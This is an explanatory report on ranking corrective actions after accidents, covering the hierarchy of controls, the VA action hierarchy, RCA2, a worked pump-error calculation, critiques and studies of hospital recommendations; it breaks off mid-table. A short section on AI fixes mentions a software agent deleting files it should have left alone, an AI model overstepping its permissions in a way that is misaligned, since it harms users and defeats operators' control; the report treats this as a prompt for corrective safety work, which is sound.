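# Strong and weak corrective actions after accidents and AI incidents

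## What action hierarchies rank and where they came from

An action hierarchy ranks possible responses to an accident by how reliably safety specialists expect them to prevent another one. Hospitals, factories and weapons programs use hierarchies that differ in detail but place changes to equipment and workplaces near the top and warnings, written rules and staff training near the bottom. The most widely copied one in health care comes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national hospital system for military veterans.

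A hypothetical tubing mix-up shows how the sorting works. A patient recovering from surgery has an intravenous (IV) line in one arm and wears a sequential compression device, a pair of leg sleeves that a pump inflates at intervals to prevent blood clots. Both use thin plastic tubing, and the ends fit together with an adaptor. After a wash, a nurse reconnects everything and joins the pump's air hose to the IV line. *RCA2* (2015), the National Patient Safety Foundation's guideline for hospital investigators, uses the same two devices to illustrate a hazard that better design can remove.

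The hospital could buy IV connectors that physically cannot attach to the pump, and throw out its universal adaptors. Such a connector is a forcing function, a design feature that makes the wrong action impossible or blocks it until a condition is met, and it counts as "stronger" on the VA's list. The hospital could also take actions the list classes as "intermediate", such as storing the two kinds of tubing in separate places or giving nurses a checklist that has them trace each line back to its source. Its "weaker" options include putting caution labels on the hoses, retraining the ward's nurses, or sending a memo reminding everyone to look before connecting.

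Corrective actions, or fixes, are changes that an organization makes after an incident to stop it from recurring or to reduce its harm. Recurrence means the same kind of incident happening again after the fix. An interim fix is a quick measure used until a more lasting one is ready.

Hospitals usually choose their fixes at the end of a root cause analysis (RCA), a structured team investigation of why an incident happened. According to the VA National Center for Patient Safety's page *Root Cause Analysis*, the goal is to establish what happened, why it happened and what changes would prevent a repeat. Teams study close calls as well as injuries. The center defines "root cause" in two ways. Its *Glossary of Patient Safety Terms* defines the term as the most fundamental reason for an event. Its guide for investigators, *NCPS Root Cause Analysis Tools*, defines it as any link in the chain of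 causes that a solution can act on to keep the problem from coming back. Under the guide's definition, a team has found a root cause only when it has found something it can change.

The National Patient Safety Foundation recommends a team of four to six people, none of whom took part in the incident. They start within 72 hours, draw up a timeline, interview those involved, visit the site and finish within 30 to 45 days. If they find a human error, they must also explain what led to it. The VA National Center for Patient Safety's guide gives "The resident manager made a dosage error" as an example of a wrong causal statement. The correct version is that the hospital had no software to check dosage limits and no dosing aids, which made an error likely, and a patient received three times the appropriate amount of insulin. This rule matters a good deal because a team that stopped at the error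 would tend to recommend retraining the person who made it rather than adding the missing safeguards.

### The industrial hierarchy of controls

The VA took its model from occupational safety, where the standard ranking is the hierarchy of controls. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a research institute within the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), promotes a five-level version, described in the CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*. An auger from an injury case published by the CDC can illustrate all five levels. The auger, a large turning screw, sat in a covered tub. The cleaning routine was to spray water into the running machine with the cover off. Clogged drains had left several inches of water on the floor.

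Elimination removes the hazard at its source. The plant might remove the auger and send the material down a chute, so there is no moving screw for anyone to fall into.

Substitution replaces a hazard with a lesser one. For machinery, *Identifying Hazard Control Options* (2025), a worksheet on the hierarchy, gives the example of a process that uses less force or speed. A slower, weaker auger would qualify. The CDC cautions that a substitute can bring its own risks, which have to be compared with the old ones.

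Engineering controls are physical or technical changes that separate people from a hazard, such as machine guards and interlocks. An interlock is a switch that keeps a machine from running in an unsafe state. The auger had no interlock, but one wired into the power circuit would have stopped the motors as soon as the cover came off.

Administrative controls are rules, procedures, schedules or training that work only if people follow them. Here they might be a written instruction to cut the power before cleaning and a training session on it.

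Personal protective equipment comes last, and employers cannot always rely on it. With the auger, for example, no glove will protect a hand from the turning screw, though non-slip boots would make a fall less likely.

The CDC explains the order by how much human effort each level needs. Elimination, substitution and engineering controls work "without significant human interaction", whereas the two lower levels need continuing effort from workers and supervisors. The CDC also says that elimination and substitution can be the hardest measures to introduce into an existing process, and are often simplest and cheapest while the process is still being designed. Accident investigators arrive after the process is in place, when these measures tend to be harder and more expensive to introduce.

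The idea is much older than the pyramid diagram that now usually accompanies it. *Preventing Illness and Injury in the Workplace* (1985), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, traces it to at least 1938. That year, the American Standards Association issued a standard for protective equipment. An attached commentary gave the example of granite cutting, where it is better to remove the dust with an exhaust system than to let it into the air and then protect the worker from breathing it. A 1947 textbook called respirators a last line of defense. A 1969 national standard on respirators made preventing air contamination the "primary objective", to be achieved by engineering means as far as feasible. In 1971 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, copied that paragraph word for word into its rules.

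So the ranking developed mainly as a way to control bad air, and the Office of Technology Assessment notes that professionals still discussed it mostly in connection with health hazards. For injuries, the National Safety Council printed a similar four-step ranking in its accident prevention manual: eliminate the hazard, enclose or guard it, train people to avoid it, and give them protective equipment. The Texas Department of Insurance, in *Reducing hazards with the Hierarchy of Controls*, credits the Council with introducing the hierarchy in 1950 and traces the prominence of the five-step form to a 2007 NIOSH initiative. It cites no source for either date, and the 1938 commentary suggests that the idea, though perhaps not the name, is older than 1950.

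Military and machinery engineers use a similar order. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), also known as MIL-STD-882E, puts eliminating the hazard by design first, followed by design changes that reduce it, engineered safety features, warning devices, and finally signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. Under this standard, a program cannot record a hazard as "eliminated" through warnings or training alone. *Understanding the Hierarchy of Controls* (2011), an article on machine safety, links the international standard ISO 12100 to an order that starts with inherently safe design, followed by guards and interlocks, and then warnings, manuals and other information for users.

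### The Veterans Affairs list

The VA set up its National Center for Patient Safety in 1998 and in 2000 replaced its hospitals' earlier procedure, called focused review, with a new RCA system. *The Veterans Affairs root cause analysis system in action* (Bagian et al., 2002) compared the two and reported that the new system had moved investigations away from human error and toward weaknesses in equipment and procedures. According to the National Patient Safety Foundation, the VA added the action hierarchy in 2001 and modeled it on the NIOSH hierarchy.

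The translation was loose. Elimination, substitution and protective equipment are not levels in the VA's list, because a hospital cannot stop using insulin the way a factory can stop using a toxic solvent, and a nurse's gloves do not protect a patient from a wrong dose. Engineering controls remain by name, and the VA National Center for Patient Safety's own version lists the word "interlock" beside them. The reasoning about human effort carried over most fully. In its 2015 guideline, the National Patient Safety Foundation describes stronger actions as tasks that rely less on people remembering to perform them correctly, and weaker actions as tasks that rely on it more. It does not describe the middle tier separately.

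The table below has the categories from the 2015 guideline, with the examples in shortened form.

| Tier | Category | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Architectural or physical plant changes | Powered sliding doors in place of revolving doors, to reduce falls |
| Stronger | New devices with usability testing | Test several blood glucose meters and pick the one that suits the patients |
| Stronger | Engineering control (forcing function) | IV tubing that cannot attach to a compression device |
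| Stronger | Simplify process | Remove unnecessary steps |
| Stronger | Standardize on equipment or process | One model of medication pump throughout the hospital; bar codes for giving drugs |
| Stronger | Tangible involvement by leadership | Leaders join safety evaluations, buy needed equipment, balance staffing and workload |
| Intermediate | Redundancy | Two nurses calculate a high-risk dose independently |
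| Intermediate | Increase in staffing or decrease in workload | Extra staff who can move to a busy ward |
| Intermediate | Software enhancements or modifications | Computer alerts for drug interactions |
| Intermediate | Eliminate or reduce distractions | Quiet rooms for programming pain-medication pumps |
| Intermediate | Simulation-based training, with refreshers and observation | Practice patient handoffs in a simulation lab, then debrief |
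| Intermediate | Checklists and cognitive aids | A checklist before anesthesia and before the first incision |
| Intermediate | Eliminate look-alikes and sound-alikes | Store similar-looking items apart |
| Intermediate | Standardized communication tools | Read verbal medication orders back |
| Intermediate | Enhanced documentation and communication | Highlight the drug name and dose on IV bags |
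| Weaker | Double checks | One person calculates a dose and another reviews the calculation |
| Weaker | Warnings | Audible alarms or caution labels |
| Weaker | New procedure, memorandum or policy | An instruction to check IV sites every two hours |
| Weaker | Training | Demonstrate the use of awkward equipment |

More than one version is in circulation. The older list from the VA National Center for Patient Safety includes a fifth weaker action, "additional study/analysis", and has no entry for simulation-based training. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a federal research agency, still includes that version in its *Event Investigation and Analysis Guide*. Commissioning a further study after an accident is therefore a weaker action on the older list and has no rating on the newer one.

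"Tangible involvement by leadership" is a surprising entry in the top tier, alongside doors and connectors, because it can depend on an executive remembering to visit a ward, just as checking a tube depends on a nurse's memory. One of its listed examples, buying equipment, does change the physical workplace. But another is balancing staffing and workload, and increased staffing is also listed separately one tier down. A team could place the same extra nurse in either tier, depending on how it words the recommendation.

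Software changes rank only as intermediate. The example given is an alert, which a busy person can click past. Software that prevents the user from proceeding can rank higher. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Patient Safety Essentials Toolkit* (2019) includes a worksheet version of the hierarchy and works through the case of a patient whose abnormal chest X-ray never reached her primary care doctor. She came back a year later with advanced lung cancer. The stronger action in that example is a system that automatically flags such results in the discharge papers and requires the doctor to acknowledge them. The weaker one is updating the policy on test results. Since the flagging system is also software, the required acknowledgment must be what makes it a stronger action.

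Training and checking each appear in two tiers. A demonstration of how to use a device is weaker, while practice in a simulator, with periodic refreshers and observation, is intermediate. If one nurse works out a dose and a colleague looks over the arithmetic, that is a double check, which is weaker, but if both work it out separately and compare answers, that is redundancy, which is intermediate. The list doesn't explain this difference, but the likely reason is that a reviewer who has already seen the answer is inclined to agree with it. A report that says only "second nurse to verify dose" doesn't make clear which tier the action belongs in.

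The VA National Center for Patient Safety expected stronger actions to reduce reliance on memory. It also described them as more likely to accomplish the desired changes, and therefore as a better return on effort. That second claim is about outcomes, and in 2002 Bagian and colleagues listed the effectiveness of RCA actions as a question still to investigate.

### The 2015 rule and the tool's users

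*RCA2* turned the list into something closer to a requirement. The title stands for "root cause analysis and action", with the second A written as a square, because its panel thought the old name left out the purpose of the analysis. The paper descends directly from the VA's work. James Bagian, who signed the introduction to the VA's guide for investigators, co-chaired the panel, and Joseph DeRosier, a lead developer of that guide, was the main author.

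The National Patient Safety Foundation asks teams to identify at least one stronger or intermediate action in each review, and it treats a review without one as a sign that the process is failing. This requirement is easy to meet, because a single checklist counts as an intermediate action even if every other recommendation is a memo. The foundation accepts weaker actions as temporary measures until stronger ones are in place. Training and new policies are often necessary to establish what staff should know and do, but it considers them unlikely to bring lasting improvement on their own.

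Later adopters made the written requirement stricter. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, repeats much of the guideline's wording in *Development of Strong Corrective Actions* (2016) but calls for one stronger or intermediate action for each root cause. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's instructions also ask for one per cause, but a note above its blank template recommends one per RCA. A team that has found five causes would need five such actions under the first wording and only one under the second.

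The guideline also divides the work between investigators and managers. The team should propose the most effective actions it can think of, regardless of cost. The chief executive or another senior manager then approves or rejects each one, and writes down the reason for any rejection so that the team can devise a replacement. Each approved action gets a deadline, one named person with the authority to carry it out, and a measure. A process measure shows whether the hospital made the change, but the same accident can happen again even after a hospital completes every action on its list. An outcome measure shows whether the change worked.

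The tool is now close to standard in North American patient safety. The Betsy Lehman Center, a Massachusetts state agency, offers hospitals its *Action hierarchy tool* and credits the VA with the original categories. Minnesota's health department distributes the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's worksheet. The Canadian Medical Protective Association gives doctors the same table in its *Action Hierarchy Tool*. ASHRM's *After Your Root Cause Analysis Tip Sheet* (2025), for hospital risk managers, calls for teams to rate the strength of every action item against the hierarchy, meet again within 60 days of the final RCA meeting, and audit whether staff have kept to the changes for 12 to 18 months.

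### Corrective actions for AI systems

AI developers also take corrective actions, for example after a chatbot gives dangerous advice or a software agent deletes files it should have left alone. A prompt patch changes the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a language model before the user's text, and leaves the model itself unchanged. A filter is a separate program or model that blocks certain inputs to an AI model or certain outputs from it. Retraining is further training that changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. This report calls the training of people "staff training". A rollback replaces a faulty model or setting with an earlier version. A permission limit restricts what an AI system can reach or do, and something outside the model enforces it. For example, an agent whose account has no right to delete files cannot delete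 them, whatever commands it issues.

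## Why design changes are ranked above training, and the objections

Design changes are ranked above training mostly because trained people still make mistakes. Anyone who repeats a task often enough will sometimes get it wrong, at a rate that depends on the task, the equipment and the working conditions. Training can lower that rate, but people forget what they learned, and a nurse who joins the ward in March gets no benefit from a session held in January. A forcing function blocks the wrong action each time anyone attempts it, so over a year it should prevent more errors than training.

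The case for ranking design changes above training starts from the premise, which is hard to dispute, that people will make mistakes. AHRQ's *Systems Approach*, a short explainer, calls it unrealistic to expect flawless performance from people in complex, stressful work, and recommends catching their errors or blocking the harm instead. It uses the psychologist James Reason's distinction between active and latent errors. Active errors happen where frontline staff interact with some part of a larger system, as when a nurse types the wrong number into a pump. Latent errors are failures of organization or design that make such mistakes likely.

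The claim that training fades is weaker as a general rule, because how quickly it fades surely depends on the skill and how often people use it. Some trainers nevertheless include permanence in their definition of a strong fix. Stoltzfus and Magee (2025), in *Getting the Most Out of Root Cause Analysis*, a course for hospital investigators, describe the strongest fixes as those that best remove the dependence on a person to "get it right", and add that these are physical and permanent rather than procedural and temporary. But a fix can remove that dependence without being permanent. A lock doesn't rely on a nurse's memory, but if any manager can turn it off in a settings menu, it may soon be turned off.

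### A worked example

To see how the argument works and what it depends on, suppose a hospital gives 50,000 infusions a year and nurses set the pump to a dangerous rate in one of every 1,000. That makes 50 errors a year.

The hospital could train every nurse in January. Suppose the training halves the error rate at first and the benefit then fades evenly to nothing by the end of December. The average reduction over the year is 25%, which leaves 37.5 errors.

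Or it could buy pumps with a lock that prevents them from starting at a dangerous rate. Suppose the lock stops 95% of errors on the pumps that have it, and 90% of pumps have it. It then prevents 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of all errors and leaves 7.25. Of those, 5 occur on pumps without the lock and 2.25 on pumps with it.

Both calculations use the same formula:

errors left = infusions × error rate × (1 − coverage × effectiveness)

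Coverage is the share of infusions the fix reaches. Effectiveness is the average share of errors the fix prevents in those infusions. The table shows the results under other assumptions. In the quarterly case, each session restores the full effect, which then fades at the same rate as before.

| Fix | Errors left in the first year |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| Training once, in January | 37.5 |
| The same, but newcomers who missed it give a fifth of infusions | 40 |
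| Training every quarter | 28.1 |
| Training that never fades | 25 |
| Lock on 90% of pumps | 7.25 |
| Lock on 20% of pumps | 40.5 |
| Lock on 90% of pumps, but staff bypass it half the time | 28.6 |
| Lock on 60% of pumps, and staff bypass it 40% of the time | 32.9 |
| Lock on 90% of pumps, installed after nine months | 39.3 |

In the original case, the lock leaves far fewer errors than training, mainly because of the assumption that the lock stops 95% of errors and training only half. Even if the effect of training never faded, 25 errors would remain, more than three times as many as with the lock. A reader who doubts the 95% and 50% figures therefore has no reason to accept the conclusion.

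The lock's advantage over training depends on how many infusions it covers. A single training session prevents more errors if the lock is in working use for less than about 26% of infusions, and quarterly training prevents more if that figure is below about 46%. Bypassed locks don't count as working, so a hospital could equip 90% of its pumps and still fall just below the 46% threshold if nurses had learned to bypass half of the locks.

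If the new pumps take nine months to arrive, the lock prevents slightly fewer errors than training in the first year and far more in the second. Interim fixes are meant for waits like this. Training also becomes less valuable once the lock is in place. On its own, training prevents 12.5 errors, but if it cuts the 7.25 errors that remain with the lock by the same quarter, it prevents fewer than two.

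As far as the literature shows, no one derived the industrial ranking from measured coverage and effectiveness. In *What is a safety ‘control’?* (2026), a systematic review of occupational safety research, Raheemy, Sherratt and Hallowell conclude that the hierarchy of controls rests more on professional consensus than on empirical evidence. They cite a 2020 study by R. L. Barnett, who reviewed 66 publications dating back to 1952, found 21 versions of the hierarchy, and concluded that such rankings generally lack a scientific foundation. The remaining argument for the ranking, from human fallibility, is plausible but only as reliable as the numbers used in it.

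### Forty-two controls from four hospitals

Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2018), in *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, doubt that the ranking suits hospitals at all. They trace most versions of it to three assumptions: incidents come from exposure to hazards, so removing the hazard works best; people are fallible, so hard stops work better than instructions; and measures near the top are usually harder to design and put in place. The third assumption means that a high-ranked measure is not necessarily good value for money.

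The researchers studied teams in four hospitals of Britain's National Health Service between 2014 and 2016. The teams had learned a method called Safer Clinical Systems, which a group at the University of Warwick developed with funding from the Health Foundation, a charity. A team using the method maps a process of care step by step, looks for ways it could fail, and plans controls for the hazards it finds before an accident happens. Six hospitals took part in this phase of the program, but two never got as far as developing controls. Of the other four, one worked on sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), one on blood clots in the veins, and two on medication safety.

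The four teams planned 42 controls in total. Two of the researchers independently sorted them into the five levels of the NIOSH hierarchy, agreed on 85.7%, and settled the rest by discussion with the third.

Only one control counted as substitution. A hospital replaced its three kinds of clot-prevention device with a single standard pump. Six were engineering controls. Five of these introduced new technology, such as an electronic system for reconciling patients' medicines. The sixth was a forcing function in prescribing software, which would not release a prescription until a pharmacist had checked it.

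The other 35 were administrative. Ten changed the design or organization of ward care, for example by keeping sepsis equipment together on a trolley or reducing noise during important tasks. Another ten changed roles or shifts, including adding pharmacist hours on a ward. Three standardized a process, three set up structured handovers or meetings, and three provided training. The rest included cross-checks, patient surveys and a noticeboard showing the month's best performers.

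These results look worse on the NIOSH hierarchy than they would on the VA's list, which puts standardizing a process in its top tier and extra staffing, fewer distractions and standardized communication in the middle. The same plan can therefore look weak or respectable depending on which hierarchy the assessor uses.

Liberati and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals may be poor at designing controls, but they suspect instead that the ranking fits health care badly. Their counts cannot show which explanation is right, because the study sorted the controls by type and did not compare their effects on patients. The case against the ranking therefore depends on the objections that accompany the counts.

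### Quality, fit and adoption

One objection is that the categories group together actions of very different quality. "Training" can mean a lecture or an immersive group simulation, and Liberati and colleagues say that treating both as one weak action is reductive. They add that some supposedly weak measures, such as redesigned teams and structured communication, have proved highly effective when aimed at particular groups of staff.

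A very good weak fix can beat a mediocre strong one. Suppose, in the worked example, that an excellent course cuts errors by 90% at first and the hospital repeats it every quarter. If the effect fades at the same rate, about 10.6 errors a year remain. A poor lock that stops only 60% of errors, on 90% of pumps, leaves 23. The VA's list partly reflects this by placing simulation training one tier above a plain demonstration.

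Written instructions vary just as much. In one exercise, Stoltzfus and Magee give a class six short instructions for folding a sheet of paper and tearing pieces off it, then ask why the results differ. The class tries again with eight steps that specify which way to hold the paper and which hand should hold the folded edge. Both sets would count as a "new procedure" on the VA's list, although the second leaves much less to chance.

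This objection refutes any claim that every stronger action beats every weaker one. It does less to weaken the ranking as a rule of thumb, which only has to be right about typical cases. A team choosing between a lock and a lecture, each of average quality, could still do well to start with the lock.

Liberati and colleagues also object that the ranking ignores how well a fix matches the hazard. They cite the safety writer Fred Manuele, who says that when a hazard arises because staff do not know a procedure, teaching them may work better than changing the equipment. The sepsis project's training, for example, covered atypical presentations of sepsis, and a physical safeguard such as a lock probably could not help a nurse recognize one.

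A forcing function acts on every exposure of the kind its designers had in mind, but not on others. The 95% in the pump example assumes that the lock fits the hospital's errors. The lock can stop a rate that is dangerous for everyone, but not one that is within the normal range and wrong for a particular patient. If the lock can detect only 30% of the hospital's errors, it prevents 0.30 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 26%, of all errors and leaves 37.2, almost exactly as many as one training session leaves.

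The action hierarchy is one step in a longer procedure. Under the National Patient Safety Foundation's guideline, teams should aim their actions at causes they have already identified, so a team that follows it should reject a lock that addresses the wrong cause before rating its strength. But the rating doesn't test whether an action addresses the right cause, so a team under pressure to include a "stronger" action could technically comply by choosing an expensive device that doesn't address the problem.

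The remaining objection is that the ranking covers only the content of a control. Liberati and colleagues distinguish this content from the support that makes a control work in an organization, such as backing from senior managers, the involvement of influential clinicians, and a sense among professionals that the change is legitimate. The ranking may also miss slow, indirect benefits like a change in culture.

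Of their objections, this is the most serious for the pump example, because the problems that reversed the order (low coverage, late delivery and workarounds) are all failures of adoption. Someone had to find the money for new pumps, keep them in repair and persuade nurses not to bypass the lock. But training depends on adoption too. Managers have to release staff from the ward to attend, and do it again next quarter. A lock needs most of its support while the hospital is introducing it, whereas training needs support for as long as the hospital wants the effect to last. Scarce organizational support could therefore be a reason to prefer the lock.

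The point about indirect benefits is harder to answer because the formula counts only one kind of error. If a team course also makes junior staff more willing to question a doubtful order, it may prevent mistakes unrelated to pumps, which the calculation would leave out.

Liberati and colleagues favor sorting controls by type instead of ranking them. Their model is Charles Vincent and René Amalberti's scheme, which has five kinds of safety strategy and treats none as inherently strong or weak. Limiting exposure to risk and holding staff to standards are the most promising approaches where the right care can be precisely defined. In more fluid settings, a hospital may do better to improve how staff monitor problems and adapt to them. The team choosing a control should be able to explain how that control will act on the hazard. Liberati and colleagues would keep the hierarchy only for minor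 uses, such as prompting ideas in brainstorming. Card and colleagues built a brainstorming tool of this kind and found that it increased the number and variety of options people came up with.

Asking for an explanation of how a fix will work is sensible under any scheme, but the ranking is still useful. A team with a month or so to finish will often have no good evidence about which of two fixes suits its ward, and a ranking at least gives it a default. Dropping the ranking altogether would also make it easier to defend another memo on the grounds that it fits local conditions. Liberati and colleagues report that Manuele suggests building the hierarchy into a structured decision process. A team could first discard fixes that do not match the cause, then choose the remaining one that depends least on memory.

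### How far a fix changes the system

Wood and Wiegmann (2020), in *Beyond the corrective action hierarchy*, criticize the VA's list on different grounds. They accept that strong fixes such as forcing functions are necessary, but argue that these improve safety one event at a time. A forcing function stops an active error or limits its consequences, but the latent conditions that produced the error can remain and cause different errors elsewhere.

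In the tubing mix-up from the start of the report, for example, new IV connectors that cannot attach to a leg-sleeve pump would earn the top rating, and they would prevent that particular mix-up. But if the hospital bought the original connectors because its purchasing department never asks nurses to try equipment before ordering it, the hospital will buy the next badly designed device for the same reason. A rule that nurses must test all new equipment would apply to every future purchase, yet it would be rated "weaker" on the VA's list because it is a new policy.

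Wood and Wiegmann propose a separate scale for this quality, which they call the systems change hierarchy. They define "systems change" and give a guide for scoring how much of it a corrective action involves on four dimensions: scope, breadth, depth and degree. The scores place the action on the hierarchy, which they intend for use alongside the VA's list. A fix can score high on one scale and low on the other. For example, the connector is strong but narrow, while the purchasing rule is broad but works only if the purchasing department follows it.

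That last condition is the main difficulty with using breadth to measure merit. Broad changes tend to need the cooperation of more people, and a reform prevents nothing if no one carries it out. Wood and Wiegmann call for further research to validate their scale. For now it has the same weakness as the older hierarchy, because experts find it reasonable but no one has shown that high scores predict fewer accidents.

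The idea has nevertheless entered practical guidance. ECRI (2024), a nonprofit that advises hospitals on safety, suggests "a systems change hierarchy tool" as one way to measure the strength of a proposed change. ECRI's checklist also covers evidence, cost-effectiveness, input from frontline staff and assessment for human users, so it gives some weight to the adoption issues that Liberati and colleagues found missing.

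### The direct-control test

Construction safety researchers have tried to replace the ranking of categories with a test that each safeguard passes or fails. Raheemy and colleagues describe the version published in 2023 by Matthew Hallowell, a co-author of their review. A safeguard passes as a "direct control" if it meets three conditions. It must target a specific source of high energy. When properly installed, verified and used, it must reduce exposure to the hazard enough that no one could reasonably expect a serious injury or death. And it must keep working when someone makes an unintentional mistake during the job, unless the mistake concerns the installation or functioning of the control.

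The energy condition comes from research on injuries. In 2017, Hallowell and colleagues found that energies of around 500 joules are typically associated with first-aid injuries, 500 to 1,500 joules with injuries that need medical treatment, and higher energies often with serious injuries and deaths. An 80-kilogram worker who falls about 1.9 meters reaches 1,500 joules. This evidence helps identify which hazards kill people, but it does not show that safeguards that pass the test save more lives than those that fail it.

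Some direct controls, such as machine guards or cutting the power to equipment before work starts, remove the exposure completely. Others, such as seat belts and fall protection, reduce the energy to a survivable level. A permit-to-work, a written authorization that workers need before a dangerous job, is not a direct control. It may support safe practice, but it cannot protect a worker who slips after the supervisor has signed it.

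The test's results do not always match the hierarchy of controls. A fall-arrest harness is personal protective equipment, the lowest level of the hierarchy, but it passes because it works when someone loses their footing. A glove or a hard hat might fail against the same fall. The test applies to each safeguard rather than its category, so it answers much of the objection about quality. Part of the objection remains, because training is meant to reduce mistakes and so fails, however good it is, a test that requires a control to work after a mistake has been made.

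It also deals better than the action hierarchy with whether a safeguard fits the hazard. A safeguard must target a named hazard before its other qualities count, so even a strong lock would not qualify if it were on the wrong machine.

The test is little help in judging adoption, however, because its conditions presuppose that workers have installed the safeguard properly and are using it. A harness passes even if half the crew never clip it to anything, and the pump lock would pass even if the hospital had fitted it to only one pump in five. In the terms of the worked example, the test measures effectiveness, and coverage has to be checked separately. Raheemy and colleagues do list verifiability among the recurring features of a control, meaning that an inspector can confirm it is present and working. An inspection would expose missing locks, but a single one could easily miss a workaround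 that nurses use only on busy nights.

Hospitals would have to adapt the test before using it. Ten times the right dose of insulin can kill a patient without any high-energy impact, so the 1,500-joule threshold has no obvious medical counterpart. Raheemy and colleagues limited their review to occupational and industrial safety, and note that controls for some other risks, including those from AI, act on information, decisions and workflows rather than physical energy.

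The question about mistakes still transfers well. The prescribing software in the British study was the only forcing function among the 42 controls. It blocks a doctor's faulty prescription until a pharmacist has looked at it, but releases it if the pharmacist misses the mistake too.

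## Which fixes investigations recommend and complete

Hospital investigators recommend staff training far more often than engineering controls such as forcing functions. *Exploring the "Black Box" of Recommendation Generation* (Lea, Lawton and colleagues, 2023) pooled 4,579 recommendations from ten published studies, of which 1,257 were for training and 16 were for engineering controls.

### How researchers count fixes

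In most studies of this kind, researchers collect the reports that hospitals wrote over a few years, match every recommendation to a category on the VA's action hierarchy, and calculate the share in each tier. They often write "strong", "medium" and "weak" for the VA's "stronger", "intermediate" and "weaker".

The matching takes judgment, because a recommendation may be one vague sentence. Kwok, Mah and Pang (2020), in *Our first review*, a study of Hong Kong's public hospitals, had two raters classify every recommendation separately. The two then discussed any differences, and the third researcher decided the cases they couldn't settle. To measure how well the raters agreed, the team used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

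kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two main raters reached a kappa of 0.647 on the recommendations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters here because most of the recommendations were weak. Two people assigning tiers at random, in the proportions the study finally reported, would agree about 70% of the time. If the published kappa refers to the three tiers, the raters agreed on about 90% of the recommendations and differed on roughly 80. Only 18 recommendations ended up in the strong tier, so the discussion of a few of these disagreements could have changed its size noticeably.

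Other teams used lighter checks. For *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?* (Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues, 2018), a study in the Australian state of Victoria, a single patient safety expert coded all the recommendations. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* (Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues, 2025), a later and broader Australian study, assigned each report to one of five researchers, who shared a codebook and met weekly to resolve unclear cases. This helps with consistency but doesn't measure how often two of them would have chosen the same tier.

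### What investigators recommend

The Hong Kong study covers all 214 serious incidents that the city's 43 public hospitals and institutes reported between October 2016 and September 2018. Almost two-thirds were medication errors that could have killed or permanently harmed a patient. The reports contained 760 recommendations. Kwok and colleagues classed 18 (2%) as strong, 116 (15%) as intermediate and 626 (82%) as weak. Training and education, including counseling, accounted for 466 recommendations, and another 104 called for further study. Ten of the 18 strong recommendations called for standardizing equipment or a process, and only two called for engineering controls.

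*Our First Review in 12 Years*, a conference abstract by the same researchers, gives the total as 658. This is almost certainly a mistake or a leftover from an earlier count, though the researchers don't explain it. The abstract lists the same 18, 116 and 626, which add up to 760, and its shares of 15% and 82% are correct only for that total. The full article uses 760 throughout.

Victoria's results look much better. Hibbert and colleagues analyzed 227 RCAs of sentinel events, a fixed list of very serious incidents that hospitals must report, from 36 public health services between 2010 and 2015. Of 1,137 recommendations, 8% were strong, 44% intermediate and 48% weak. But 165 of the RCAs (72%) contained no strong recommendations, and 31 contained only weak ones.

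Victoria's investigators may have been better at their job, but the two sets of incidents also differed. Only 62 of the Hong Kong cases were sentinel events, and the other 152 were incidents that could have caused serious harm. A team may well put less effort into redesigning a ward after a close call than after a death. Differences in coding rules probably explain less of the gap, because Kwok and colleagues borrowed some of their categories from the Victorian study.

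*Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) examined 302 RCAs conducted from 2001 to 2008 at a 750-bed academic medical center in New York State. In 196 of them, the team proposed no solutions. The other 106 produced 499 solutions, which the researchers sorted into 14 types of their own rather than the VA's tiers.

Training was the most common type of solution in the breakdown by Kellogg and colleagues, with 100 (20%), followed by process changes with 98 (19.6%) and policy reinforcement with 76 (15.2%). There were also 44 policy changes, 34 cases of counseling and 24 changes to the physical environment. Training, counseling, policy reinforcement and policy changes together made up 51%. The abstract gives a total of 731 solutions, but the 14 types add up to 499, and the published percentages match only that total.

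"Policy reinforcement" means reminding staff of an existing rule. After surgeons left a sponge inside a patient, one team wrote that "our counting policy is effective as written despite this occurrence" and recommended re-emphasizing the policy at staff meetings. The hospital investigated 25 cases of objects left inside patients over the eight years. Kellogg and colleagues suggest that these cases kept occurring because the solutions were poor. That is plausible, but the study has no comparison with a hospital that tried stronger fixes, and a hospital performing about 35,000 operations a year could still have a few such cases annually under a fairly good policy.

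### Newer counts

The pattern has not changed much since. Bowditch and colleagues randomly sampled 300 investigations from 2022 and 2023 into incidents at the highest level of harm, with 100 each from New South Wales, Victoria and Queensland. The reports contained 1,006 recommendations. Some included more than one kind of action, so the researchers assigned 1,314 strength codes, of which 6% were strong, 51% intermediate and 43% weak. In almost every report, the investigators stated that they had used a systems approach, which looks for causes in equipment, workload and management as well as in individual behavior.

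*Putting the ‘Action’ in RCA2* (2024) covered 148 corrective actions that followed 67 safety events at one US academic medical center in 2020 and 2021. Of these actions, 84 (56.8%) were weak, 36 (24.3%) intermediate and 15 (10.1%) strong, while 13 lacked enough information to rate. The share of strong actions is the highest among the main studies, though it comes from a single hospital.

National investigators do no better than hospitals on this scale. In *From safety science to operational reality*, Peerally, Sutton and colleagues (2026) applied the hierarchy to reports that England's Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch published in 2021 and 2022. Of the 39 recommendations, 36 were weak, three were intermediate and none were strong. They say they analyzed 22 reports, but their breakdown lists 11, which account for all 39 recommendations. The comparison with hospitals is a little unfair,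 because a national body can't refit a ward. Peerally and colleagues also point out that national recommendations may be right to address policy and training if hospitals then turn them into stronger local measures.

| Study | Setting | Reports or events | Recommendations | Strong | Intermediate | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kellogg and colleagues | One US hospital, 2001–2008 | 302 | 499 | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated |
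| Hibbert and colleagues | Victoria, 2010–2015 | 227 | 1,137 | 8% | 44% | 48% |
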